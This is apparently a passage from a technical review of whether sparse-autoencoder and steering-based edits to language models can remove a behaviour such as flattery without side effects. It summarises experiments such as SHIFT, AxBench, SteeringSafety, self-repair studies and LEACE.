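These experiments also suggest that variance is a poor measure of importance, and later comparisons of SAEs support this. *ReSAE* (2026) trained dictionaries after removing the part of each activation that was linearly predictable. These dictionaries explained less variance than ordinary SAEs, but the model's predictions worsened less when reconstructions replaced the activations at several layers at once. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one place in Gemma-3 1B. Unexplained variance had almost no correlation (between −0.11 and −0.01) with errors in predicting the sign of an edit's effect.

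Gurnee and coauthors at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in July 2026. For each token in the vocabulary, they computed a direction that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. They also computed vectors for many concepts by recording the activation after "Tell me about" each concept and subtracting the average for 100 others. They then split each concept vector into the best approximation that used only 16 of the token directions and a remainder. The approximation typically accounted for just 6–7% of the vector's variance.

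To test which component mattered, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced either the small component or the remainder for the chosen item with that of another item. Swapping the small component put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The remainder's effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the token directions in later layers. They had scaled all the changes to the same size, which favours the small component because it is naturally about a quarter as long as the remainder. But in a related experiment, where the model had to report an injected concept, the remainder had little effect even at several times the strength.

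A critic can take this as a warning about every reported figure for variance explained. If 7% of a vector can control the answer, a dictionary that reconstructs 93% of it may have missed the part that matters. Engels and colleagues' curve leaves 22% unexplained at a million latents, which is more than enough to contain such a part. A proponent can reply that most of the vector had almost no effect on the answer, so most dark matter may be equally harmless. Sixteen directions were also enough to describe the part that did matter.

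The right reading for a given SAE depends on whether the influential component is in its reconstruction or its error. The experiment does not show which, because its remainder was what the token directions missed rather than what an SAE missed. Shi and colleagues note that the report found only a small fraction of SAE latents aligned with the influential part of activation space, but the report did not test whether SAE reconstructions preserve that part.

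The task also favours the token directions, because the researchers chose them for their effect on the model's output, which is what the test measured. They report that the model still produces fluent text and parses its input when they suppress this part of its activations. Flattery might be a concept that the model could name if prompted, but if it is closer to an automatic habit of phrasing, much of it could lie in the 93%.

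### Looking for the concept after an edit

The most direct way to check whether an edit misses something is to remove a concept and then look for it. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) describes a test close to this. The researchers took a standard benchmark in which a classifier detects a concept from a model's activations, and ablated the latents that the benchmark had selected for that concept. When the classifier no longer detected the concept, they searched for a change to the edited activation that would make it detect the concept again. They found one in 82% of these cases on average, and in 75% when they ruled out changes along the directions that the ablated latents read from.

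The concept could therefore reach the classifier by routes other than the selected latents. This does not show that the concept had survived the ablation, because an update can add information to an activation as well as uncover what is already there. Even if the concept had survived, it could have been in other latents of the same dictionary rather than in the error, and a developer could ablate those too.

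In *ESSI* (2026), Baker built a check of this kind into the edit. The method removes objects from an image generator's pictures by rescaling latents while keeping the error. A separate classifier reads the edited activations, including the error, and the method strengthens the edit until the classifier detects the object in at most 5% of the places where it did before. If something in the error keeps the object detectable, the method rescales the latents more strongly. The classifier may then miss the object even though the information in the error remains, and a new classifier trained on the edited activations might detect it again. Baker also warns that later parts of the generator can restore the object, and so measures success on the finished images.

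A direct test would train a classifier to find the concept in e alone, then check whether removing only that part of e changes the model's behaviour. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a language model. The nearest evidence is indirect. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the error, many of the latents were interpretable, so the error contains recognisable features. It is unknown whether these include the remains of concepts that an editor has already ablated.

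## How clean have edits through learned features been in practice?

The faults of current dictionaries matter to a developer only if they change how an edited model behaves, and experiments on edited models have had mixed results. In one classifier, ablating SAE latents removed the influence of gender, and the classifier could still recognise professions. In chatbots, steering with latents has mostly had weak effects and made answers worse. A plain instruction in the prompt has worked better.

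### Removing gender from a classifier

The best case for proponents is SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), which Marks and colleagues introduced. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell biographies of professors from those of nurses. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Its accuracy was 61.9% overall but only 24.4% in the worst of the four groups.

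To repair the classifier, they found the 67 latents that contributed most to its accuracy and looked at the texts that activated each one. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession and set those to zero. One of the 55 was active on words about women in women's biographies and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. A latent they kept was active on "nurse" and "RN". At no point did they use labelled biographies in which gender and profession came apart. A later version of the paper repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, ablating 43 of 46 latents. The table gives accuracy in the worst group, in percent:

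| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random latents ablated | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Neurons ablated | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 91.9 | 93.1 |

Ablating the same number of random latents had no effect, so the choice of latents mattered. Ablating neurons worked much less well than ablating the chosen latents, even though the researchers used the balanced data to pick the neurons most responsible for detecting gender. Those neurons also helped the classifier recognise professions. This is good evidence that latents can be cleaner targets than neurons.

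The side effect to look for here is damage to the recognition of professions, and the published accuracies are enough to estimate it. Let A be the accuracy on biographies that fit the training pattern (male professors and female nurses) and B the accuracy on the rest. For the rest, a right answer about profession is a wrong answer about gender, so

profession accuracy = (A + B)/2

gender accuracy = (A + 1 − B)/2

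The original Pythia classifier's predictions matched the person's profession in 61.9% of biographies and their gender in 87.4%. These figures imply 99% accuracy on biographies that fit the training data's link between gender and profession (male professors and female nurses) and 24% on those that didn't (female professors and male nurses). After SHIFT, accuracy was 92% on the first kind and 85% on the second. A classifier trained on balanced data reached 92% and 94%, so the edit did no visible damage on the first kind and left some of the gender bias in place on the second.

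The result for Gemma was less clean. SHIFT reduced gender accuracy to 51.5%, which is about chance, but A and B were only 78% and 75%, compared with 96% and 94% for training on balanced data. The edit therefore removed the influence of gender but also harmed the recognition of professions. Marks and colleagues then retrained only the final classifier on the original biased biographies, which restored profession accuracy to 95% while gender accuracy stayed near chance. The information about professions must have survived the edit in a form that the old classifier could not use well.

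The task may be too easy to reveal much about surgical patches. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that ten of the 55 latents produced most of the improvement in Pythia. These ten came from the SAE at the embedding layer, where an activation represents little more than the current token. Ablating only these ten raised worst-group accuracy to 72.3%, while ablating only the other 45 gave 58.5%. The post also describes a new classifier trained on the model's early activations after pronouns and gendered titles were deleted from the biographies. It scored 89.2%, about the same as SHIFT with retraining, without using an SAE.

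SHIFT might therefore have worked because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it could fail wherever deleting words fails. A reply to the post accepts that this is possible and that there is only very weak evidence SHIFT would work more generally. The reply also points out an advantage of SHIFT: looking through the latents can expose a misleading correlation that nobody had noticed, whereas someone deleting gendered words must already know that gender is the problem.

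The accuracies also cover only a classifier for two professions. Setting the same latents to zero in a chatbot might make it use "he" and "she" badly, a serious side effect that would not show up in this test.

### Steering a chatbot towards a concept

Most steering benchmarks add a concept to a model's answers and check what happens to the rest of the answer. The best known is AxBench, which Wu and coauthors published in 2025. It gives a chatbot ordinary instructions and tries to make it bring up an unrelated concept. Another language model then rates each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it expresses the concept (C), how relevant it is to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

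O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or zero if any of the three ratings is zero. On average, prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894. A learned edit along a single direction, called ReFT-r1, scored 0.543, and steering with SAE latents scored 0.165.

These scores don't show whether the SAE edits were too weak or too damaging. A fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the concept scores zero, and so does fluent text about the concept that ignores the instruction.

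Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, report the ratings separately. They compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 chatbots, using concepts from the same source as AxBench. The table gives results for the 9-billion-parameter model on 50 concepts, with each method at the strength that gave its best overall score. All figures are changes from the unsteered model on the scale from 0 to 2:

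| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| SAE latent | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

A-PSR learns a direction for every layer and adjusts the strength of the push at each token. The simpler difference of means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. The SAE latent had the weakest effect of the five, and its loss in relevance alone was larger than its gain in concept. A stronger push would not have helped, because the researchers had already chosen the best of 14 settings.

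They also tracked side effects on nine other measures, including general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and the refusal of harmful requests. They expressed each change as a share of the measure's range and averaged all eleven. At its best setting, A-PSR's average loss was 12 percentage points. On both models, any steering method with a stronger effect than prompting also had larger side effects. This result depended little on how they weighted the measures. In more than 99% of a million random weightings, no other method beat prompting on both effect and side effects. That share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger when the weights were concentrated on a few measures.

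This average could understate how much a model has changed, because an improvement on one measure offsets a loss on another. Weak steering sometimes raised scores on unrelated tests. On a test of general knowledge, reversing the steering direction removed some of those gains or turned them into losses. An edit that causes such a gain is not surgical, even though a developer might welcome the gain.

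Side effects can also be worse on inputs that the developers did not use to choose the edit. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on English prompts, then tested the methods on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. For the SAE latent in the larger model, the gain in concept rose from 0.20 in English to 0.27 in the other languages, but the loss of relevance also rose, from 0.30 to 0.44. In the smaller model, relevance fell more in the other languages than in English for 11 of the 13 methods that worked well enough to compare.

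These results may not carry over directly to patches, for two reasons. The benchmarks test adding a concept where it does not belong, whereas a patch usually removes something. The SAE method also steers at every token, and ablation might do better because it acts only when the latent is active.

### Were the latents badly chosen?

AxBench relied on a language model's descriptions of latents. If a description was wrong, the benchmark would penalise the latent for failing to produce a concept it had never represented. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by labelling latents with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their questions on eleven Stack Exchange forums. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked how well that predicted each tag. They dropped rare tags, as well as latents that seemed to have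 little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

They then steered Gemma-2-9B by setting each latent to a fixed value at every token, while keeping the SAE's error. They chose the strength separately for each latent, whereas AxBench, by their account, had used one strength for all of them. On several forums, SAE steering now scored about as well as AxBench's reference result for LoRA, a common method of light retraining. It still scored below prompting.

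The answers improved most in how well they expressed the concept, and on that measure the gap with prompting had mostly closed. Relevance and fluency probably account for much of the remaining gap. If so, better labels mostly fixed steering's weak effect but not its side effects. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than in products.

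Their selection also made the task easier. Prompting did better with the new labels too, possibly because the topics were simpler. More importantly, they kept whichever latents matched a tag best, whereas a developer who wants to remove flattery has to work with whatever latents the dictionary has for it. The result shows that some latents control their concepts well, but not how often a particular concept has such a latent.

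The scoring adds some uncertainty to all of these comparisons. In AxBench's own check, the automatic ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.58, about the same as people's ratings correlated with each other (0.57). Jørgensen and Hansen also found on-topic answers that the automatic judge had scored zero for concept. Errors like these should partly average out over many concepts, but small differences between methods may not mean much.

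### Effects on other safety behaviour

Some of the earliest evidence of side effects came from O'Brien and coauthors, who tried in 2024 to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chatbot, safer by amplifying a latent associated with refusal. The model became much better at refusing harmful requests, but its scores on general tests fell, including on questions that had nothing to do with refusal.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for such effects more systematically. They steered three chatbots with 2 to 8 billion parameters to change one kind of safety behaviour at a time, such as social bias or hallucination, and measured the others on 18 datasets. Their five methods find a direction by comparing activations on contrasting prompts. None of the methods used SAE latents, so the results concern steering along learned directions more generally.

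They calculated two numbers for each edit. If a test's score is y before steering and y′ after it, with 1 as a perfect score, then

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y)/(1 − y) over the target's tests

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² over the other tests)

An edit that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the remaining gap, so its effectiveness is 0.5. Entanglement is calculated by squaring the changes on other tests, so a gain on one can't cancel a loss on another. This makes it stricter than Yang and colleagues' average, but it can still be low when a single test changes a lot. If an edit moved one of 16 other tests by 0.4 and left the rest alone, its entanglement would be only 0.1.

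All five methods had substantial entanglement. The worst damage was to social behaviours, including sycophancy, where scores fell by up to 76%. Steering that reduced refusals often also harmed judgments about everyday morality, by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination changed how often models agreed with political statements, by anywhere from 25% to the right to 28% to the left. Because even the direction of this shift varied, developers could not assume that a side effect found in one model would appear in another.

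These figures are the extremes across many combinations of method, model and target, so a typical edit did less harm. However, Siu and colleagues excluded from the main results any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Edits that barely affected ordinary text could still change specific behaviours, so a general check like this is not enough to show that a patch is surgical.

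### Erasing knowledge and objects

Experiments on removal are closer to what a patch is for. Farrell and coauthors (2024) used SAE latents to make two small Gemma chatbots forget hazardous biology, testing them on multiple-choice questions. Individual latents could remove the answers to some of the questions with little effect outside biology. But setting a latent to zero did not work. The researchers had to give it a negative value, so that the edit subtracted more than the latent had contributed. With a multiplier of −2, for example, the new activation is

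h′ = h − 3zᵢdᵢ,

which removes the latent's contribution three times over.

Plain ablation may have failed because other latents or the SAE's error also carried the knowledge, though the experiment did not show where the rest of it was. When Farrell and coauthors combined several latents to cover more topics, the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing retraining method.

A later method, CRISP (2025), picks out latents in several layers that are active on the unwanted material, then trains the model's weights to make them less active. On two language models, it removed hazardous knowledge more successfully than earlier methods while preserving both general ability and harmless knowledge from the same field. Using latents therefore does not always cause the side effects that Farrell and coauthors found. But CRISP uses the latents to guide retraining, so its success is not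 evidence that subtracting a latent's direction is clean.

In Cassano and coauthors' experiments with image generators, as with CRISP, the latents were more useful for finding a concept than for removing it. The latents located the concept correctly, but erasing it with negative values left artifacts in 43–61% of images.

### Which experiments tested selectivity?

A large effect on the target behaviour shows that a latent influences it, but not that the edit is selective. In 2024, Templeton and coauthors amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet until the model described itself as the bridge. The latent clearly had a strong influence, but an edit that changes a model's answers about its own identity is not confined to one topic.

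To test whether an edit is selective, experimenters also have to measure something that should have stayed the same. AxBench measured the relevance and fluency of the steered answers, as did Jørgensen and Hansen, but these measures reveal only gross damage, not changes in other behaviours. Yang and colleagues measured a much wider range of effects, although many of their measures were of general abilities. Overlap is mostly a risk to a feature's near neighbours, so a patch against flattery could leave a model's mathematics intact and still ruin its politeness. The hardest and most informative tests therefore measure a behaviour closely related to the target.

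SHIFT passed a test of this kind in Pythia and, after the classifier was retrained, in Gemma. CRISP passed another by preserving harmless knowledge from the field it was editing. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) tested whether two especially closely related behaviours could be separated in Gemma-2-9B: stereotyping people by their demographic group and recognising which groups particular names are associated with. A crude edit could reduce stereotyping by removing the model's ability to recognise the groups at all. The experimenters instead found and ablated latents that contributed to the stereotypes, then measured stereotyping and recognition separately. Stereotyping fell, and the model recognised names as well as before.

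These successes make it hard to argue that every edit through latents seriously damages related features. But they involve properties that are easy to name and label, each paired with a related property that is just as easy to test. The LessWrong post on SHIFT criticizes the field's usual examples for this, such as gender and profession, or a review's sentiment and the type of product. It suggests separating flattery from correctness in a reward model, the network that scores a chatbot's answers during training, instead. When the post appeared, its writers knew of no one who had tried this.

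## Is superposition the cause of the side effects that have been measured?

If overlap between directions causes side effects, the cosine between two behaviours' directions should predict how much steering one changes the other. Researchers who tested this got conflicting results. In the largest test, similarity between directions explained less than a quarter of the variation in side effects. An edit can also cause side effects for several reasons that would apply even if the network's features did not overlap.

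### Steering 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, listed 67 behaviours, such as empathy, strictness in refusing and giving examples. For each behaviour, they calculated a direction as the difference of means from about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair calling for the behaviour and the other suppressing it. The directions reliably changed the intended behaviour in 52 cases for Gemma-3-4B, 52 for Gemma-3-12B and 47 for Qwen2.5-7B.

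They applied each working direction at five strengths to 96 prompts, including vague requests, coding problems and angry complaints, and sampled four answers each time. Another language model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each pair of behaviours i and j, they fitted a line to behaviour j's scores against the strength of the push along behaviour i's direction. They multiplied the slope by the range of strengths to get the side effect in points. They kept the strengths low enough for the text to stay coherent.

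Depending on the model, between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a reliable side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but a few were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points. These results all depend on the automatic judge. A second language model ranked answers in nearly the same order as the judge, but when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 important behaviours, agreement with the judge met the researchers' standard for only four.

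Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This counts against the simplest version of the superposition argument, in which many tiny overlaps add up to visible damage. A random direction in a crowded layer overlaps slightly with almost every feature, so steering along it should have caused some of that damage. The evidence is limited because the control was small. Also, if the features occupy only part of the space, a random direction may overlap with them less than they overlap with one another. But the result fits the earlier calculation, in which nearly all the harm came from a few close neighbours.

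*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues instead that irregular steering is not just a sign of badly chosen directions, because some overlap is unavoidable. But the results with the random directions suggest that a typical amount of overlap has little effect.

The side effects that Ong and colleagues found also had a simple structure. In all three models, one pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance: steering that increased initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching also reduced terseness, or the reverse. They estimated that the side effects had fewer than five effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 when they shuffled the data. Accidental overlaps between unrelated features should look more like the shuffled data, so much of the variation probably comes from something the behaviours share. Answer length explained at most 19%, so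 it can't be the whole explanation. But about half of the individual side effects remained largely unchanged when the researchers removed the main pattern, and overlap could have caused many of those.

### Opposite effects in the two directions

Ong and colleagues tested the cosine as a predictor by leaving out one behaviour at a time and predicting its side effects from the rest. The plain cosine explained 6% of the variance in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. Adjusted versions reached at most 23%, and the best version differed between models, so a developer could not have known in advance which to use.

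One reason for the poor predictions is that side effects are not symmetric. Among pairs in which each behaviour reliably affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so any forecast that uses only the cosine must predict the same effect both ways. When the two effects have opposite signs, at least one of those predictions will be wrong.

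Opposite effects do not rule out interference, however. The direction that later layers read for a behaviour need not be the one an editor pushes along. Suppose the steering directions for thoroughness and uncertainty are v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), while the model reads the two behaviours along r₁ = (1, −1) and r₂ = (0.5, 1). Each direction increases its own behaviour, and the side effects are

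r₂ · v₁ = 0.5

r₁ · v₂ = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2

The signs differ even though the whole calculation consists of dot products between overlapping directions.

The forecasting method that Ong and colleagues propose uses separate directions for pushing and reading. On ordinary, unsteered text, they train a linear probe rⱼ to detect each behaviour a few layers after the edit. On the same text, they fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. The forecast for behaviour j when someone steers behaviour i is

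rⱼ · (Wvᵢ)

The rank correlation between the forecast and measured order of side effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the plain cosine. A rank correlation is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated orders. For the tenth of effects predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

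The new method's advantage over the cosine is smaller than the asymmetry argument suggests. On the same test of signs, the cosine was right 66% to 75% of the time, and the difference between the two methods was too small to distinguish from chance. When the new method flagged a large side effect, it was right at least 90% of the time, but it flagged only about a fifth of the large side effects.

A further analysis gives more support to the idea that side effects come from some kind of overlap. The researchers steered the models, recorded how the later activations changed, and fitted each reading direction to the side effects of the other steered behaviours. The rank correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The fit can't serve as a forecast, because it requires the steering experiments that a forecast is meant to replace. But it suggests that a dot product with the right reading direction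 captures much of the pattern of side effects, and that ordinary probes often fail to find that direction.

### Behaviours are not single features

Even a perfect match between overlap and side effects would not be evidence of superposition, because the direction for a behaviour may combine several features. Suppose flattery is equal parts warmth and agreement, and consolation is equal parts warmth and sadness. If the three features are perpendicular and of equal length, the directions for flattery and consolation have a cosine of 0.5. Steering against flattery would then also weaken consolation, even with no superposition.

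Cosines this large are common between behaviours. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between concise and expert writing, and 0.46 between casual and empathetic writing. Unrelated directions would typically be much closer to perpendicular, so shared features are the more natural explanation. However, superposition could place a few features unusually close together.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six chatbots towards behaviours such as sycophancy and hallucination, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. In five of the six, the cosine between the steering direction and a direction for refusal explained at least 85% of the variance in steering's effect on compliance. Ong and colleagues looked for a similar relationship with refusal and found none. The two teams used different models and requests,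 and Li and colleagues tested far fewer steering directions, so it's hard to tell how general either result is.

Li and colleagues also removed the refusal component from each steering direction before using it. This shrank the side effect by only 11% to 25% on average, whereas it should have eliminated the effect if that component were the whole cause. The overlap evidently causes some of the side effect, but much less than its ability to predict the effect would suggest.

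In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) made a whole set of steering directions perpendicular. They steered answers towards and away from each of psychology's "Big Five" personality traits and compared the scores, on a scale from 1 to 5. In Llama-3-8B, steering for openness changed openness by 3.1 points and neuroticism by 3.5 points in the opposite direction. With perpendicular directions, these changes fell to 2.9 and 3.0. The largest side effect of steering for agreeableness grew from 2.8 to 3.1 points. The text also became less fluent.

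In the numerical example above, making v₂ perpendicular to v₁ turns it into (0, 1), and its effect on thoroughness changes from −0.2 to r₁ · (0, 1) = −1. This removes the overlap between the two steering directions but increases v₂'s overlap with r₁, the direction the model reads for thoroughness.

Side effects are not always this severe. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that steering towards nervousness also changed carelessness 18% as much, in the direction expected from the correlation between the two traits.

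Bhandari and colleagues attribute the entanglement to training data in which certain traits go together. If the model has learned "warm and obliging" as a single feature, no direction will separate the two. But the entanglement may instead come from the examples researchers used to find the direction. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), researchers tried to separate warmth from sycophancy, which is close to what the developers of a flattery patch would need. Many examples that should have shown only one trait seemed to contain both. Even after they made the directions perpendicular, the region for warm but not sycophantic text was nearly empty. Better examples could fix this kind of entanglement without any change to the model.

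Neither explanation has direct support from the training data. Ong and colleagues came closest to checking this by scoring unsteered answers. The behaviours that tended to appear together in those answers barely matched the main pattern of side effects, so this tendency doesn't explain why steering one behaviour also changes others.

### Steering with single latents

Latents of a sparse autoencoder should come closer to single features than directions for whole behaviours do. Duan steered with 300 latents in each of four models and measured two properties of each latent. Let Δᵢ be the change in the model's output scores on text i, and Δ̄ the average change over all the texts. Then

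stability = average of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

collateral = (number of later latents that move by more than 0.05) / (average length of Δᵢ)

A stable latent pushes the output along much the same line on every text. One with low collateral disturbs few later latents for the size of its effect. (Some of that disturbance is presumably intended. If someone steers towards French, a later latent for French ought to move.)

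Before any steering, Duan calculated several statistics for each latent. The one closest to superposition is crowding, the average absolute cosine between a latent's direction and its nearest neighbours. Others were the length of the latent's encoder direction and the size of the change it would cause if it acted directly on the output. Duan then used combinations of these statistics to pick latents that should steer cleanly and others that should not, and compared the two groups on new text. The table gives the strongest single predictor in each model, with its rank correlation, and the benefit of choosing the supposedly clean latents:

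| Model | Strongest predictor | Benefit of screening |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Crowding, for collateral (0.47) | More stable, 13% less collateral |
| Pythia-70M | Direct effect on output, for collateral (0.39) | More stable |
| Gemma-2-2B | Encoder length, for stability (0.35) | 4% less collateral |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct effect on output, for collateral (0.46) | 26% less collateral |

Screening helped in every model, though only a little in Gemma, and each group had just 25 to 32 latents. A developer with several candidate latents for flattery could use screening to avoid the worst ones with little effort.

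The results are mixed evidence that superposition causes the side effects. Crowding was the best predictor of collateral only in GPT-2 Small. Even there, its rank correlation of 0.47 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank. In Pythia, a combination of geometric statistics barely predicted collateral, though crowding helped predict stability.

Crowding is also partly a property of the dictionary. Feature splitting and absorption both create latents with similar directions, even when the model's own features are perpendicular. Duan repeated the Llama experiment with a dictionary four times as wide for the same layers of the same model. The statistics still predicted side effects, but screening improved only stability, when previously it had improved only collateral. The model's superposition did not change, so the dictionary must affect which latents look clean.

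### Later layers can undo a clean edit

An edit that changes only one feature at the edited layer may still affect other features later, because each later layer transforms the activation and can turn perpendicular directions into overlapping ones. This would explain why the refusal effect mostly survived in Li and colleagues' experiment. They suggest that later layers may have regenerated the removed component, though it's also possible that refusal depends on several directions and the experiment removed only one.

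Ong and colleagues have some evidence that the transformation matters. Their forecasts became worse on every model when they left out the matrix W and compared the steering direction directly with the probes. Including W helped only modestly, perhaps because a single matrix is a crude model of several nonlinear layers. Either way, a developer can't certify a patch by checking angles at the edited layer. This gives the critic a reason to expect side effects even without superposition, but some of the effects in later layers are the model using the feature, and a patch has to change those.

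### Self-repair

Removing part of a network can also cause other parts to compensate. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues disabled attention layers while a language model was recalling facts. Another attention layer often then had a larger effect on the answer, which partly made up for the loss. The researchers found this puzzling because a model never loses a layer in normal use, so there is no obvious reason for it to have developed this ability.

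In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found the same compensation on general text when they disabled single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. It occurred in several models but was incomplete and varied a great deal from head to head.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) resolve the puzzle in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They asked four chatbots whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal for the answer, and other components opposed these neurons even when nobody had edited the model. Suppose the main neuron adds 5 to the score for the right answer and an opposing component, which responds in proportion to it, subtracts 1, leaving 4. Disabling the neuron also removes the opposition, so the score falls by 4 instead of 5, and the opposing component appears to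 have compensated for the loss.

To test this, Ahmad and colleagues gradually moved the main neurons from their normal values to the values they would have for the opposite answer. If λ is 1 at the normal value and −1 at the opposite one, their model of another component's contribution is a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

A component's slope γ is negative if it opposes the main neurons and positive if it reinforces them. Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contributions at settings in between fairly well, whereas a backup that switched on only after a failure would not have produced a straight line. The proportions may be different elsewhere, because the evidence comes from one kind of question and the researchers had selected components whose weights linked them to words about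 truth or falsity.

The slope also tended to be steeper when the direction that a main neuron writes was closer to the direction that a later component reads (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). But this overlap may be a useful connection that the model learned, whereas the interference in premise 1 is an unwanted by-product of crowding. Components communicate by reading directions that other components write, so any working network would have some overlap of this kind.

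The main risk of self-repair is that a patch won't fully remove its target. Even if the flattery direction were perfect and the features perpendicular, ablating that direction might cause other components that had been suppressing flattery to stop. Self-repair therefore supports the critic's conclusion, but for a reason other than superposition. Developers could include the suppressing components in the patch, and Ahmad and colleagues' results suggest that the weights would help find them.

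A model can also recover by reading the text it has already written. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five models with latents unrelated to the user's question. In 3.8% of its answers, Llama-3.3-70B went off topic, explicitly started again and gave a better answer while the steering was still active. The smaller models did this less than 1% of the time. Llama corrected itself even more often when it was unsteered and given an off-topic opening, so reading the earlier text probably accounts for much of the recovery. These edits added an irrelevant topic, but a model might also return to its usual behaviour in this way after a patch.

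### Values outside the usual range

Edits can also cause damage by producing activations that the model rarely or never encounters. McKenzie and colleagues found that weak steering did little, while strong steering made the text incoherent. The artifacts in Cassano and coauthors' edited images may have had a similar cause. But unusual activations are unlikely to explain most of the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured, because they excluded steering strengths that made the text degenerate. The side effects also grew roughly in proportion to steering strength, whereas damage from unusual activations would more likely appear suddenly.

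Ablation is not automatically safer. Suppose a neuron's value is 10 when a statement is true and 12 when it is false. Setting the value to zero moves it far outside that range. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that zero ablation can have this effect, and that even replacing the value with its average can shift it too far on some inputs.

In this example, a developer could remove the signal by setting the neuron to 11. That requires knowing the neuron's value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. Such pairs are easy to write for true and false statements but harder for flattery, because removing the flattery from a reply may also make it less warm.

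## Can better-aimed edits or differently trained models keep a patch local?

Null-space editing, Matryoshka SAEs and screening latents in advance have all reduced leaks but not eliminated them. Other researchers have looked for edits that provably remove a concept, better parts of a network to edit, or ways to train a network so that its parts are easy to separate. The cleanest removals so far come from networks trained to keep chosen knowledge in separate parameters. But developers usually have to choose that knowledge before training, so this method is little help with faults they discover afterwards.

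### Erasing a concept exactly

Suppose developers have labelled many replies as flattering or not and recorded the model's activations. Belrose and coauthors, in *LEACE* (2023), give a formula for hiding the label from linear classifiers. Let g be the difference between the average activations of the two groups, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. The edit is

h′ = h − g · (gᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (gᵀΣ⁻¹g)

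LEACE moves activations along g so that both groups end up with the same average. No linear classifier can then get a lower average loss than one that gives every reply the same answer, as long as the loss is convex, like logistic regression's. Many edits would achieve this. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that, among those that multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change. The developers need labels to fit the formula, but not to apply it to new text.

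The factor Σ⁻¹ lets the edit read the concept along one direction and subtract it along another. Suppose flattery z and politeness s are each 1 or −1, independently and equally often, and

h = z(1, 0) + s(0.6, 0.8).

The flattery and politeness directions have a cosine of 0.6. An edit that projects out (1, 0) subtracts (z + 0.6s)(1, 0), so it also removes some politeness. LEACE measures flattery along (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to the politeness direction, so it subtracts exactly z(1, 0) and leaves politeness unchanged despite the large overlap.

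This works because two dimensions have room for two features. If a third independent feature t, also 1 or −1, lies along (0, 1), the formula subtracts (z + 0.37s − 0.29t)(1, 0). The edit still removes all the flattery, but it now also subtracts an amount that depends on the other two features.

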